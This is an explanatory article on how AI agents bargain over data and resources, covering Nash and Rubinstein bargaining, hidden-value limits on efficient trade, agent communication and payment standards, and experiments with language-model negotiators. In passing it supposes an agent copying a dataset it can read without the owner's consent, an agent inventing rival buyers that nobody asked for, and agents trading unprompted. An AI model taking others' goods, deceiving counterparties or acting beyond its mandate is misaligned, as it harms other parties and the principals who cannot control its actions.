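# Bargaining between AI agents over resources and data

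## What bargaining between AI agents is

AI agents bargain when they settle the terms of an exchange by making offers to each other and accepting or rejecting them. An AI agent here means an AI system that uses tools and takes many steps toward a goal without a person approving each one. Agents can bargain over money, data, computing time or access to a system, or just over which of them gives way.

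Suppose one agent holds a dataset and would lose 40 credits of value by sharing a copy, perhaps because the data are worth less once a competitor also has them. A second agent values the copy at 70 credits. Neither agent knows the other's figure.

Agents usually act for a principal, the person or organisation whose interests the agent is meant to serve, and the 40 and the 70 are best read as what the copy is worth to the two principals. Each figure is a reservation value, the worst terms a party would accept, which means the lowest price for the seller and the highest for the buyer. Because 70 is more than 40, a trade creates a surplus of 30 credits, the difference between the two values. The price only determines how the two parties divide that surplus. At a price p, the seller gains p − 40 and the buyer gains 70 − p, so at 45 credits the seller gains 5 and the buyer 25, and at 55 each gains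 15.

These gains are measured against the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if they make no deal. In the example, neither side gains anything without a deal. But if the buyer could come out 20 credits ahead by getting similar data elsewhere, it would pay this seller at most 50. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) uses the standard term "individually rational" for an outcome that leaves every party at least as well off as no deal. With the original figures, every price from 40 to 70 meets this condition.

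The example is hard because of private information, meaning facts relevant to the bargain that only one side knows. It can persist even when the parties know a lot about each other. In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein describe two cars at an intersection. Each can tell from the other's lane where it is going, but not how much getting there is worth to it. Game theorists handle this by giving each party several types, which are the versions of that party that the other side considers possible. To the buyer of the dataset, the seller might be a type whose minimum price for a copy is 20 credits, 40 or 90. An offer of 50 would be enough for the first two types but not the third.

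An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own. Suppose the seller sets a price in advance and the buyer sets the most it will pay. If the seller insists on 55 and the buyer will pay up to 55, they trade, and neither can do better by changing its own plan. A higher price or a lower limit would prevent the trade, a lower price would earn the seller less, and a higher limit would change nothing. The same reasoning works for 41 and for 69. It also works if the seller insists on 100 and the buyer refuses to go above 10, because neither can reach a worthwhile deal by changing its plan alone. So an equilibrium need not be fair or even include a trade. When values are private, a strategy must also include a plan for every type, such as the 20-credit seller and the 90-credit one.

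### What an agent can do

*Automated Negotiation* (Jennings, Faratin and colleagues, 2001) says that a negotiating agent must at minimum be able to make proposals and respond to them. If the only responses are yes and no, negotiation is slow. A buyer whose offer of 35 credits is rejected can guess that it should offer more, but not how much more. If the offer also covers a delivery date and a right to resell, the buyer doesn't know which term was the problem. The paper describes two better replies. An agent can send a critique, such as "the price is fine but the date is too late", or a counter-offer, which gives no reasons but proposes a specific deal that the sender prefers.

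The effect of refusing an offer depends on the rules. Under alternating offers, the party that refuses proposes next. *Extremal Behaviour in Multiagent Contract Negotiation* (2011) describes a harsher arrangement, in which only one of two agents makes proposals and the other's first rejection ends the process. Negotiation software has to distinguish these cases. The *ResponseType* documentation for NegMAS, a Python negotiation library, lists separate replies for rejecting an offer, ending the negotiation, waiting, and not responding.

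Silence has a definite meaning only where a convention gives it one. In a Dutch auction, the auctioneer calls out falling prices, and silence means "not at that price". Elsewhere, a silent agent may be unwilling, slow, or broken. Leaving the talks is clearer, since it ends them and puts both sides at their disagreement points.

An agent with tools may also be able to take goods without asking. No list of negotiation moves includes this, because negotiation rules assume that goods change hands by consent. If the buyer's agent has read access to the folder containing the dataset, it can copy the data and pay nothing. The buyer then gains 70 and the seller loses 40. The total gain is 30, the same as in a sale, but taking without consent can also destroy value. If the seller's loss were 90, no price would suit both sides, so no sale would happen. The buyer would still gain 70 by copying the data,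 so the copying would go ahead and destroy 20 credits of value. Requiring the seller's consent prevents such transfers.

### Fixed rules, free language, and exchange nobody asked for

Computer scientists were building negotiating programs long before language models existed. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, writing in 1996, cite work going back to 1978. In some of this early research, the programs shared out tasks within a system that had one overall goal. Zlotkin and Rosenschein instead studied machines built by separate designers, each with their own goals. They distinguished the protocol, which fixes the permitted deals and the order of offers, from the strategy, which is how an agent plays within those rules. They compared this to the difference between the rules of chess and a player's choice of moves. They drew on John Nash's 1950 model of bargaining and argued that game theory suits computers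 unusually well, because its idealised player adopts a complete plan before the game starts and sticks to it, as conventional programs do and people rarely do.

A simple protocol from this period is monotonic concession, which *A negotiating protocol for group decision support systems* (2021) traces to Rosenschein and Zlotkin's work of 1994. Each agent opens with the proposal that is best for itself. If the proposals don't satisfy both sides, at least one agent has to improve its offer to the other, and this repeats until they agree. Say the dataset's seller opens at 85 credits and the buyer at 25, and each concedes 10 per round. The asking price goes 85, 75, 65, 55 while the bid goes 25, 35, 45, 55, and they meet in the fourth round. Neither agent learns the other's reservation value. An agent that conceded only 2 credits a round would have done better against this opponent, so researchers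 put a good deal of work into concession strategies. Albayaydh and Zhao point to 1998 work by Faratin, Sierra and Jennings on formulas that set the next offer from the deadline and the opponent's behaviour, and to the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, which pitted such strategies against each other.

Larger problems needed a different approach because n agents can divide m resources in n^m ways, which is already 59,049 for three agents and ten datasets. *Extremal Behaviour in Multiagent Contract Negotiation* studies schemes that reach an allocation through a series of two-party deals instead of a central arbiter. The drawback is that a cautious agent will reject a deal that leaves it worse off now, even if later deals would more than make up for the loss, because it cannot count on anyone proposing them. Work on rule-based bargaining continues, and *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*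 (2025) treats alternating offers as the standard protocol for two parties, with an extended version for three or more.

Delegated bargaining in free language is newer. A principal tells a language model something like "sell a copy of this dataset, and don't go below 40", and the model writes the messages itself. In Project Deal, an Anthropic experiment, AI agents traded this way on behalf of the company's staff. The messages can contain reasons, flattery or bluffs as well as prices, and it may take interpretation to tell whether the parties have agreed. Albayaydh and Zhao encountered this problem when they had two language models negotiate with and without a structured protocol, with 30 trials per condition. With the protocol, both models always reached a deal. In free conversation, the success rates were about 97% and 93%, but the gap between the conditions had looked much larger until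 the researchers corrected errors in the software that detected agreements. The remaining difference is one or two negotiations out of 30, which is weak evidence that the protocol helps.

The two approaches can be combined by putting language models into a setting with traditional rules. This doesn't automatically restore the old guarantees, because an agent may fail to play the best strategy even when the rules make that strategy simple. Albayaydh and Zhao also ran a sealed-bid auction in which bidding one's true value is always the best strategy. (For a single item, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so bidding below one's true value can lose the item but never lowers the price.) One model bid its exact value in every trial. The other did so in only 3.3% of trials, though it usually came close. The item still went to the bidder who valued it most every time, so the deviations didn't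 reduce efficiency in this auction.

In the remaining case, unprompted exchange, agents share or trade without a designer or user asking them to. For example, the second agent might be told only to build a good forecasting model, discover that another agent on the same company's servers holds useful data, and offer some of its computing time for a copy. Unprompted exchange is harder to study than delegated bargaining because people are less likely to be recording a negotiation they didn't ask for.

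*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, classifies economies of AI agents by origin and permeability. An intentional economy is built deliberately, for instance as a safe place to experiment, while an emergent one arises as a side effect of many people adopting agents. People often call both kinds "emergent", which blurs an important difference. Permeability is how much the agent economy and the human economy affect each other. In the dataset example, a bad deal hurts people outside the agent economy if the credits convert into dollars, but not if they exist only inside a sealed test.

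Tomašev and colleagues apply the word "emergent" to whole economies. A single bargain is emergent only when agents start exchanging things without being told to. Bargaining by fixed rules is intentional, because people wrote the protocol and entered the agents. A delegated deal is also intentional, because a principal ordered it, so haggling by agents that were told to haggle is not emergent. A tactic that nobody requested can be, as when an agent told only to sell invents rival buyers. The market that forms from many delegated deals can also be emergent if nobody planned it, even though each deal was intended.

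Tomašev and colleagues are concerned with the market-level version. They expect that, without deliberate effort, a vast and highly permeable agent economy will emerge by accident. This is a starting assumption of their paper, not a result, but their scenarios show how such an economy could grow out of ordinary errands. In one scenario, two personal assistants, each asked only to make a booking, try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One pays the other to yield, and the assistant that yields can spend the payment on a request its user cares about more.

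### How agents reach and pay each other

Two agents from different companies need a common way to exchange messages before they can bargain. The main open standard for this is Agent2Agent, or A2A, which Google launched in April 2025. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations back A2A, and it runs in production in supply chains, financial services and mobile phones. An agent publishes an "agent card", a file describing what it can do and how to reach it. Other agents read the card and send the agent tasks without a person arranging the handover. A companion standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), connects agents to tools and data.

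A2A is designed on the assumption that the other agent is opaque. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, that a client sees the other agent's card and the progress of its task, but not its model, memory, tools or plans. Agents therefore normally bargain with private information. An agent can formally decline a task by ending it in the state "rejected". Any further message to that task produces an error, so an agent that wants to haggle has to keep the task open or start a new one. A2A and MCP carry the messages, but the agents choose their own strategies. Albayaydh and Zhao stress that nothing in either standard makes the resulting bargain efficient or fair.

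Payment has its own standards, such as AP2 (the Agent Payments Protocol), which covers proof that a user authorised a purchase. The user signs a "mandate" that sets limits such as a budget, and the agent can buy within those limits while the user is away. A budget is close to a reservation value, so a seller who saw a limit of 70 credits would have little reason to ask for less. According to AP2's description, the payment mandate, which contains the budget, goes to the payment companies, while the merchant receives a separate mandate about the items and the purchase.

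Another standard, x402, handles payments. The crypto exchange Coinbase contributed it to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation (2026), which announced 40 members in July 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation's *402 Payment Required* (2026) describes how a server answers a request by stating its terms, the client sends back a signed authorisation, and the server reports that the payment has settled. Hwang Seung-ik (2026), in the Korean column *에이전트가 결제하는 시대, 승부는 표준에서 갈린다*, cites the project's own count of about 75 million payments in 30 days, worth about 24 million dollars, or an average of 32 cents each.

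Those three steps amount to a posted price, with no place for a counter-offer, so the 75 million figure is not a count of bargains. A server that charges 55 credits for the dataset sells it to the buyer who would pay up to 70, but a server that charges 75 loses the sale, even though a price of 65 would have left both sides better off.

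## Dividing a known gain from trade

Suppose both agents know the seller's figure of 40 credits and the buyer's figure of 70. They then know that a trade is worthwhile and only have to settle how to divide the 30-credit surplus. For years, economists tended to think that the division depended on a vague "bargaining ability" that their theories left out, according to the survey *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989).

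### Nash's solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, took a different approach. He assumed two highly rational bargainers with equal skill and full knowledge of each other's preferences, and asked what any sensible agreement between them would look like. He measured each side's gain from the disagreement point. In modern terms, he imposed four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the bargainers never settle on a deal if another one would leave both better off.
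- Symmetry: if their positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if deals that they would not have chosen become unavailable, their choice stays the same.
- Independence of scale: measuring one side's gain in different units does not change the deal.

Nash proved that the only rule that satisfies all four is to pick the deal with the largest product of the two gains. For the dataset, that product is (p − 40)(70 − p). It equals 200 at a price of 50, 225 at 55 and 200 at 60. Its slope, 110 − 2p, is zero at 55, so 55 is Nash's price and each side gains 15.

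When credits measure both sides' gains, efficiency and symmetry already give this answer. The product of the gains matters more in barter. In Nash's example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on his scale and Jack gains 5 on his, so the product is 60, and no other swap has a higher one. The two scales share no unit, so we can't conclude from these numbers that Bill did better.

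Other axioms can lead to other prices. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived a different unique solution in which each side's gain is proportional to the most it could hope to gain. Suppose the buyer's principal has capped the payment at 60 credits, and both agents know it. Nash's price stays at 55, because the cap only rules out prices that the agents would not have chosen. With the cap, the seller can hope to gain at most 20 credits and the buyer 30, so under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule they divide the surplus 12 to 18 and the price falls to 52.

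A better alternative also changes the price. If the buyer could gain 20 credits from a substitute dataset, and that becomes its disagreement point, the product is (p − 40)(50 − p) and the price drops to 45. The buyer then gains 25 credits, which is the 20 it could have had anyway plus half of the remaining 10. In general, each credit added to one side's no-deal outcome shifts the price by half a credit in its favour. Making the seller's no-deal outcome 20 credits worse would also lower the price to 45, so the buyer can benefit from threatening to do that.

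### Taking turns

Nash's axioms describe an agreement but not how two agents would reach it. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, supplied a process:

1. One agent proposes a price.
2. The other accepts, which ends the talks, or rejects.
3. After a rejection, a round passes and the agent that rejected makes the next proposal.
4. They carry on like this with no limit on the number of rounds, and earlier offers bind nobody.

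Delay makes a deal worth less. Each agent has a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the fraction of a deal's value left after one round of waiting. At 0.9, a gain of 10 credits in the next round is worth 9 now.

The ordinary definition of equilibrium can't single out a price, since it allows 41 and 69 as well as 55. A price of 69 is an equilibrium only if the buyer believes the seller would refuse 68, but at a discount factor of 0.9 the seller would lose more by refusing than the one credit it hopes to gain. Rubinstein therefore used a stricter standard, subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires each agent's plan to be its best choice at every point in the talks, including after unexpected offers. This rules out threats that an agent would not want to carry out.

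To find the division, count the surplus as 1. Let d1 be the discount factor of the agent that proposes first and d2 that of the responder. Call x the share that the first agent keeps whenever it proposes, and y the share that the second keeps whenever it proposes. If the second agent rejects an offer, it proposes in the next round and keeps y, which is worth d2·y to it now. The first agent has to offer that much and has no reason to offer more, so

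1 − x = d2·y.

The same reasoning with the roles reversed gives 1 − y = d1·x. Substituting for y in the first equation gives 1 − x = d2 − d1·d2·x, and therefore

x = (1 − d2)/(1 − d1·d2).

With both discount factors at 0.9, x is 0.1/0.19, or about 0.526, so the first proposer keeps about 15.8 of the 30 credits. The price is therefore about 54.2 if the buyer proposes first and about 55.8 if the seller does. Patience can matter more than going first. If the seller's discount factor is only 0.8, the price is about 48.6 when the buyer proposes first and about 50.7 when the seller does.

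This shows that the division is an equilibrium, but not that it is unique. To show that it is the only one, the survey by Binmore and colleagues gives an argument that narrows the range of shares the first proposer could get. With both discount factors at 0.9, a responder that refuses can get at most the full 30 credits in the next round, worth 27 now, so the proposer can secure at least 3. But when the responder's turn to propose came, it would have to leave the other side at least 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 credits. It could therefore keep at most 27.3, worth about 24.6 now, which raises the first proposer's minimum to about 5.4. Repeating the argument raises the minimum and lowers the maximum until both reach 15.8.

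In this equilibrium the agents agree at once. If the buyer offers 54.2, the seller can accept and gain 14.2 credits now, or refuse and gain 15.8 a round later, which is worth the same to it, so it has no reason to refuse. The seller would refuse any lower offer, which would cost the buyer money. The theory therefore predicts no refusals, and an actual refusal is evidence that some assumption has failed. Economists have mostly explained refusals by hidden values, but the seller might also be more patient than the buyer thinks, have misunderstood the rules, or not reason this way.

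### When a better alternative counts

Rubinstein's process also changes the earlier calculation about the substitute dataset. Suppose the buyer can get the substitute only by walking away, and it is worth 10 credits to the buyer. The buyer expects about 15 credits from the talks, so it would not leave for 10, and the seller can ignore the threat. If the substitute is worth 20, the buyer would leave, so the seller has to match the substitute with a price of 50, but need not go down to 45.

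The result is different if the talks can collapse without anyone choosing to end them, for example because the seller's server may go offline after any refused offer. The buyer would then have to use the substitute, and Nash's original calculation applies. The table gives the price in each case, assuming a very short gap between rounds.

| Value of the buyer's alternative | Price if the buyer must choose to leave | Price if the talks may collapse |
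|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 55 |
| 10 | 55 | 50 |
| 20 | 50 | 45 |

*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the two approaches on human bargainers. The prediction that an alternative matters only if the bargainer would take it performed well against the conventional one, but it depends on the order of moves. The survey describes a variant, due to Shaked, in which an agent can leave right after the other side refuses its offer, as a caller can hang up the telephone. "This is my final offer" can then be a credible threat in one equilibrium and an empty one in another. The same ambiguity arises in software that lets an agent close a session as soon as its offer is refused.

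### What delay costs an agent

AI agents lose much less time to haggling than people do, because they can exchange an offer every few seconds. If the dataset loses 10% of its value per day and each round takes ten seconds, the discount factor per round is about 0.99999. The advantage of going first is then less than a thousandth of a credit, and the model's price is almost exactly 55. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) proved the general result that the alternating-offers outcome approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible.

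Differences in patience, by contrast, affect the price no matter how short the rounds are. If the buyer's gain shrinks twice as fast per day as the seller's, the buyer gets only a third of the surplus and pays 60. Evidence from human trade gives this some support. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites an analysis of over 25 million eBay negotiations, which found that more patient buyers got lower prices.

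If the agents can only name whole credits, an agent with a discount factor above about 0.97 loses less by waiting a round than by conceding one credit. It can then credibly hold out for that credit, and every division of the surplus becomes an equilibrium. The 1989 survey describes this problem for a dollar divided into cents but concludes that price steps are usually fine enough for it not to matter. That may not hold for fast software agents. At ten seconds a round, with the 10% daily loss assumed above, even steps of a hundredth of a credit are too coarse to avoid the problem. The theory may then predict any price from 40 to 70, and habit or convention would have to settle it.

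Tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, are a different kind of cost because an agent pays roughly the same for each message however much is at stake. Rubinstein showed that fixed costs produce extreme results. Suppose each round costs the buyer 0.01 credits and the seller 0.02. When the buyer proposes, it can exploit the 0.02 the seller would lose by waiting, but the seller can exploit only 0.01 when it proposes. Over an unlimited number of possible rounds, this small difference adds up to the whole surplus, and the price is 40 if the buyer opens and 40.01 if the seller does. It is hard to believe that a real seller would give up 15 credits over a hundredth of a credit. Equal costs are more relevant because two copies of one model pay the same for tokens. Rubinstein's model then has many equilibria, and in some of them a side refuses offers even though neither side is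 hiding anything.

When offers can expire, refusing one risks ending the talks. If each refusal has a 10% chance of ending them for good, leaving both sides with nothing, the agents behave as if their discount factors were 0.9, and the prices are again 54.2 and 55.8. A fixed deadline leads to a more uneven split. The agent that makes the last possible offer can demand nearly all of the gain, because the other side's only alternative is no deal. If that agent loses nothing by waiting until then, it has no reason to accept less earlier.

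### How language models compare

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested how ten frontier models bargain over a single item, with the same model playing both seller and buyer. In one condition, both sides knew the seller's cost and the buyer's value. The researchers used 15 pairs of figures between 20 and 100, alternated which side opened, and set a limit of two, four or six messages. The agent sending the last message could only accept or reject, so the opener also made the last possible offer. Delay did not reduce the surplus before the limit. Game theory therefore predicts that the opener will get nearly all of the surplus at all three lengths.

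With two messages, some models came close to the game's equilibrium. GPT-5.1 sellers took an average of 97.3% of the surplus when they opened and 0.4% when they responded. For the dataset, those shares would mean prices of about 69.2 and 40.1. With six messages, the same model's shares were 74.5% and 32.6%, and several other models moved further toward an equal split. Erdogan and colleagues score each agreement by Nash's product, scaled so that an equal split gets 1. GPT-6 Sol averaged only 0.06 and Claude Opus 5.5 only 0.24 with two messages, but they reached 0.83 and 0.92 with six. Grok 4.7 was an exception, and its sellers still took 98.7% when they opened the longer talks. More messages therefore moved most of these models away from the equilibrium and closer to Nash's solution. GPT-5.1 also failed to reach a deal in about 2 of 30 negotiations with four messages, although both sides could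 see that one was worthwhile.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested bargaining under different rules. Agents named prices simultaneously for up to six rounds and traded at the average of the two prices once the bid reached the asking price. When both sides knew both limits, all five models settled at or slightly below the midpoint, equivalent to about 53 to 55 credits for the dataset. They took between 2.8 and 4.6 rounds on average. This doesn't contradict Rubinstein, because these agents lost nothing by waiting.

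In Liang and Xu (2026), *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, nine models bargained for up to ten rounds over the quantity and total payment in a supply contract. The researchers told each agent both discount factors, which set how much value a deal lost with each round of delay, but only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. The models took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in an equilibrium that accounts for the buyer's private information. With both discount factors at 0.9, the models captured 95.2% of the attainable surplus before counting delay, but only 74.7% after counting it, compared with 97.5% in equilibrium.

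Some of the extra rounds were useful. The strongest models took longer than the weakest, 3.25 rounds against 2.75, but found contracts worth 98.9% of the attainable surplus before delay costs, compared with 91.0%. The delay cost was only a number in a prompt, and the rounds themselves took seconds. Liang and Xu distinguish the patience that a principal writes into an agent's instructions from the principal's real cost of waiting. The principal can change the instructed patience without changing the real cost, whereas a human bargainer has only one level of patience.

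In all of these price negotiations, the midpoint looks fair and is also efficient. For the negotiations described earlier, Albayaydh and Zhao built a trade in which an even split looks fair but wastes value. Two agents divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. One values A at 2 points per unit and B at 1, and the other has the opposite preferences. If each agent takes all of the good it prefers, they get 200 points each. If they split both goods evenly, they get 150 each, or 75% of the possible total. Both outcomes are symmetric, but only the first satisfies Nash's efficiency axiom.

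The two models in these trials were small versions of Llama. The agents bargained in free conversation, under the structured protocol for alternating offers, and under the same protocol with software that checked each message against the rules before delivering it. The table shows how much of the possible total the agents obtained when they reached a deal.

| Model | Free conversation | Protocol | Protocol with checks |
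|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.3% | 75.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76.1% | 83.5% | 82.8% |

In free conversation, both models did about as well as if they had split everything evenly. The protocol helped the larger model but hardly changed the smaller one's average. The checks made results more consistent, especially for the smaller model, whose standard deviation fell from 15.2 to 8.3 percentage points. There is little sign that they improved the average deal.

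This is a weak test of Nash's theory, because each agent knew only its own values and was told not to reveal them. Some of the lost value may be due to secrecy and some to the models' limited ability. But Erdogan and colleagues also ran a barter game in which newer models knew all the values, and the models still left gains unclaimed. GPT-6 Sol obtained 90.8% of the available gain and GPT-6 Luna 79.0%. Without money, an agent can often increase its own share only by proposing a swap that reduces the total, and the models proposed many such swaps.

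### Rational players as a yardstick

Nash assumed highly rational bargainers, which language models arguably are not. In 19.2% of negotiations, the weakest models in Liang and Xu's study accepted contracts that lost money for one party, although they had been instructed to reject such offers. In one of Albayaydh and Zhao's transcripts, an agent made a counter-proposal and then wrote "ACCEPT" beneath it. Game theory does little to explain these errors, which are not miscalculations about payoffs. Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that training models to be agreeable may push them toward early concessions and equal splits, but they did not test this.

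The usual reply is that the theory can serve as a benchmark without describing how agents think. People depart from it too. In the ultimatum game, where one person proposes a division and the other can only accept or refuse, people often refuse low offers even though refusing leaves them with nothing. The benchmark is still useful because without it nobody could say that three rounds were too many or that an even split had wasted 100 points. The rate of accepted losses also differs clearly between models. It was 0.6% for mid-tier models and zero for the strongest, so the objection has much less force against capable agents than against weak ones.

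This reply works only if the test can distinguish rational bargaining from simpler habits. An agreement at 55 doesn't, since an agent that always splits the difference would also reach 55. A better test keeps 40 and 70 fixed and changes something else that should move the price, such as patience or an outside option. Liang and Xu varied patience, and the announced discount factors accounted for 90% of the variation their design could explain in how agents divided the surplus. So these agents were not just splitting the difference, but they didn't follow Rubinstein's model exactly either. In his model, greater patience never hurts a bargainer, so a principal should tell its agent to be as patient as possible. When Liang and Xu counted the principal's real cost of delay, the best patience setting depended on the AI model and on whether it was buying or selling.

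The yardstick also applies only to two agents. With three agents taking turns, the survey gives an example in which any division can be an equilibrium once the discount factor is at least one half. Albayaydh and Zhao tested a three-agent task, dividing five jobs with different costs, and only 1 of 24 trials succeeded. They compared each result with the lowest-cost assignment of jobs, which is well defined for any number of agents. However, a flaw in the set-up gave every condition the same strict message format, which may explain the failures more than the bargaining does.

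## Why worthwhile trades fail when values are hidden

When both values are known, the theory predicts that two agents will agree at once. Suppose instead that the seller's agent knows only its own cost of 40 credits, and the buyer's agent knows only its own value of 70. Each thinks the other's figure is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. If we draw many pairs of costs and values at random from that range, the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost in half of them. The average surplus over all pairs is 16.7 credits, counting zero where no trade is worthwhile, and two self-interested agents can't obtain all of it.

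### The incentive to misstate a value

A trusted intermediary could ask both agents for their values in private. If the buyer's reported value was above the seller's reported cost, the dataset would sell at a price midway between the two. If both agents reported honestly, every worthwhile trade would happen and no others would.

But the seller can gain by overstating its value. Suppose the buyer reports truthfully and the seller raises its report from 40 to 41. In 59% of cases the buyer's value is above 41, so the seller still makes the sale and receives half a credit more. In another 1% of cases the buyer's value is between 40 and 41 and the seller loses the sale, but that sale would have earned it less than half a credit. The seller should keep raising its report until the two effects balance at 60. It then gains 12 credits per attempt on average, compared with 9 if it is honest. The buyer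 has a similar reason to understate its value. When both sides misreport, some pairs that would both benefit from a trade fail to make one.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

A cleverer pricing rule would not fix this, as Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved. Their theorem is about one seller, one buyer and one indivisible item. Each side's value is independent of the other's and can fall anywhere in a continuous range. The two ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance that a trade is worthwhile. Under these assumptions, no way of bargaining satisfies all four of these conditions:

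- Efficiency: the item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and never otherwise.
- Incentive compatibility: each agent expects to do best by reporting its true value, provided the other does the same.
- Individual rationality: an agent that knows its own value never expects to lose by taking part.
- Budget balance: the seller receives what the buyer pays, with no subsidy from outside.

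The theorem still applies when agents don't report their values to an intermediary, as in most real negotiations, because of a result called the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, an intermediary could ask both agents for their true values, work out what each would have done in that equilibrium, and impose the outcome those actions would produce. If an agent could gain by lying to this intermediary, it could also have gained by playing differently in the original game, which would then not have been in equilibrium. So the theorem covers haggling, auctions and free conversation between language models, as long as the agents play equilibrium strategies.

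The conditions conflict when, for example, values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 credits. A seller with a cost of 40 can pretend that its cost is 41. It would get whatever a 41-credit seller gets, plus one credit each time it sells. To have no reason to lie, the 40-credit seller must expect to gain more than the 41-credit seller by about one credit times the chance of a sale. If trade is efficient, that chance is about 60%. Adding up these differences from a cost of 100, where the expected gain can be zero, down to 40 gives a minimum expected gain of 18 credits. The average minimum over all possible sellers is 16.7 credits, and the same reasoning gives 16.7 for buyers. Together, the two sides need 33.3 credits on average, but trade creates only 16.7.

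An outsider could cover the gap with a subsidy. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculated the smallest one that would work, and for these evenly spread values it is 16.7 credits per attempted bargain, equal to the average gain from trade. One method is to charge the buyer the seller's reported cost and pay the seller the buyer's reported value. Neither agent's report then affects its own price, so neither has a reason to lie. In the example, the buyer would pay 40 credits, the seller would receive 70, and the outsider would supply the other 30.

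Without a subsidy, some worthwhile trades have to fail unless agents are compelled to take part. Myerson and Satterthwaite point to schemes by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet in which agents report their values honestly and trade is efficient without a subsidy. But an agent with an unfavourable value may expect to lose under these schemes, and would leave the talks if it were free to.

### How much a sealed offer loses

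Chatterjee and Samuelson worked out a specific case in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). The buyer and the seller each submit one sealed price. If the bid is at least as high as the asking price, they trade at the midpoint, and otherwise they don't trade. With values spread evenly from 0 to 100, the game has an equilibrium in which

bid = ⅔ × value + 8.33

ask = ⅔ × cost + 25.

We can check the seller's formula by assuming that buyers follow theirs, which spreads their bids evenly from 8.33 to 75. When a seller with cost c raises its asking price a slightly, it gains half the increase on every bid above a, and those bids span a range of 75 − a credits. It also loses the sales to buyers who bid almost exactly a, each of which would have earned it a − c. At the best asking price the gain equals the loss, so (75 − a)/2 = a − c, which gives a = ⅔c + 25.

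In the dataset example, the buyer bids 55 and the seller asks for 51.7, so they trade at 53.3. If the buyer values the dataset at 60 instead of 70, the buyer bids only 48.3. That is below the seller's ask, so they don't trade, even though a trade would have created 20 credits of surplus.

The agents trade only if the buyer's value is at least 25 credits above the seller's cost. About 44% of worthwhile trades therefore fail, but these are the less valuable ones, with an average surplus of about 12 credits. On average, the agents obtain 14.1 of the possible 16.7 credits, or about 84%. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that for these values no equilibrium of any voluntary, unsubsidised bargaining game does better. A new protocol could make it easier for AI agents to reach this 84%, but they could not exceed it as long as they are strategic and their values stay hidden.

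Other common arrangements do worse. The table compares them for the same evenly spread values.

| Arrangement | Share of possible surplus | Outcome for a cost of 40 and a value of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed offers, traded at the midpoint | 84% | Trade at 53.3 |
| Price fixed at 50 for everyone | 75% | Trade at 50 |
| Seller names a price, buyer accepts or refuses | 75% | Trade at 70, leaving the buyer no gain |
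| Intermediary that maximises its own profit | 50% | No trade |

The x402 payments described earlier follow the pattern in which the seller names a price. The last row is relevant to companies that run marketplaces for agents. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the most profitable intermediary allows a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 50 credits, and it keeps half of the surplus from those trades.

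The 84% figure is a best case, because the sealed-offer game has worse equilibria, including one in which every seller asks for 100, every buyer bids 0 and nobody trades. The figure also depends on values being evenly spread. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, proved that for any independent distributions the best possible rule secures at least half of the surplus, and that in some cases it can hardly do better. Until then, researchers knew only that the worst case lay between about 32% and 74%. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed that even a fixed price can guarantee half when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

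### When the obstacle disappears

The theorem doesn't apply when everyone knows that the seller's cost is below 50 and the buyer's value is above 50, because a price of 50 always works. It also doesn't apply in some cases with only a few possible values. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, all with equal probability. At a fixed price of 2, both sides are willing exactly when the trade is worthwhile. But even a small chance of values in between makes the theorem apply again.

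The theorem also assumes that what an item is worth in money doesn't depend on how rich its owner is. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, instead assume that people want the item more when they are richer. They find that efficient trade is then possible if private information doesn't affect the parties' preferences too strongly.

An outsider can also make honesty easy by setting the price, because the agents then only have to say yes or no. This helps only if we don't count trades that one side would refuse at that price, and it works badly for larger deals. Segal-Halevi and Hassidim (2017), in *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices*, proved that with M kinds of goods, no rule that keeps agents honest can guarantee more than 1/M of the possible surplus, even when outsiders fix all the prices. With ten different datasets, the guarantee is at most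 a tenth, though this is the worst case and typical results could be much better.

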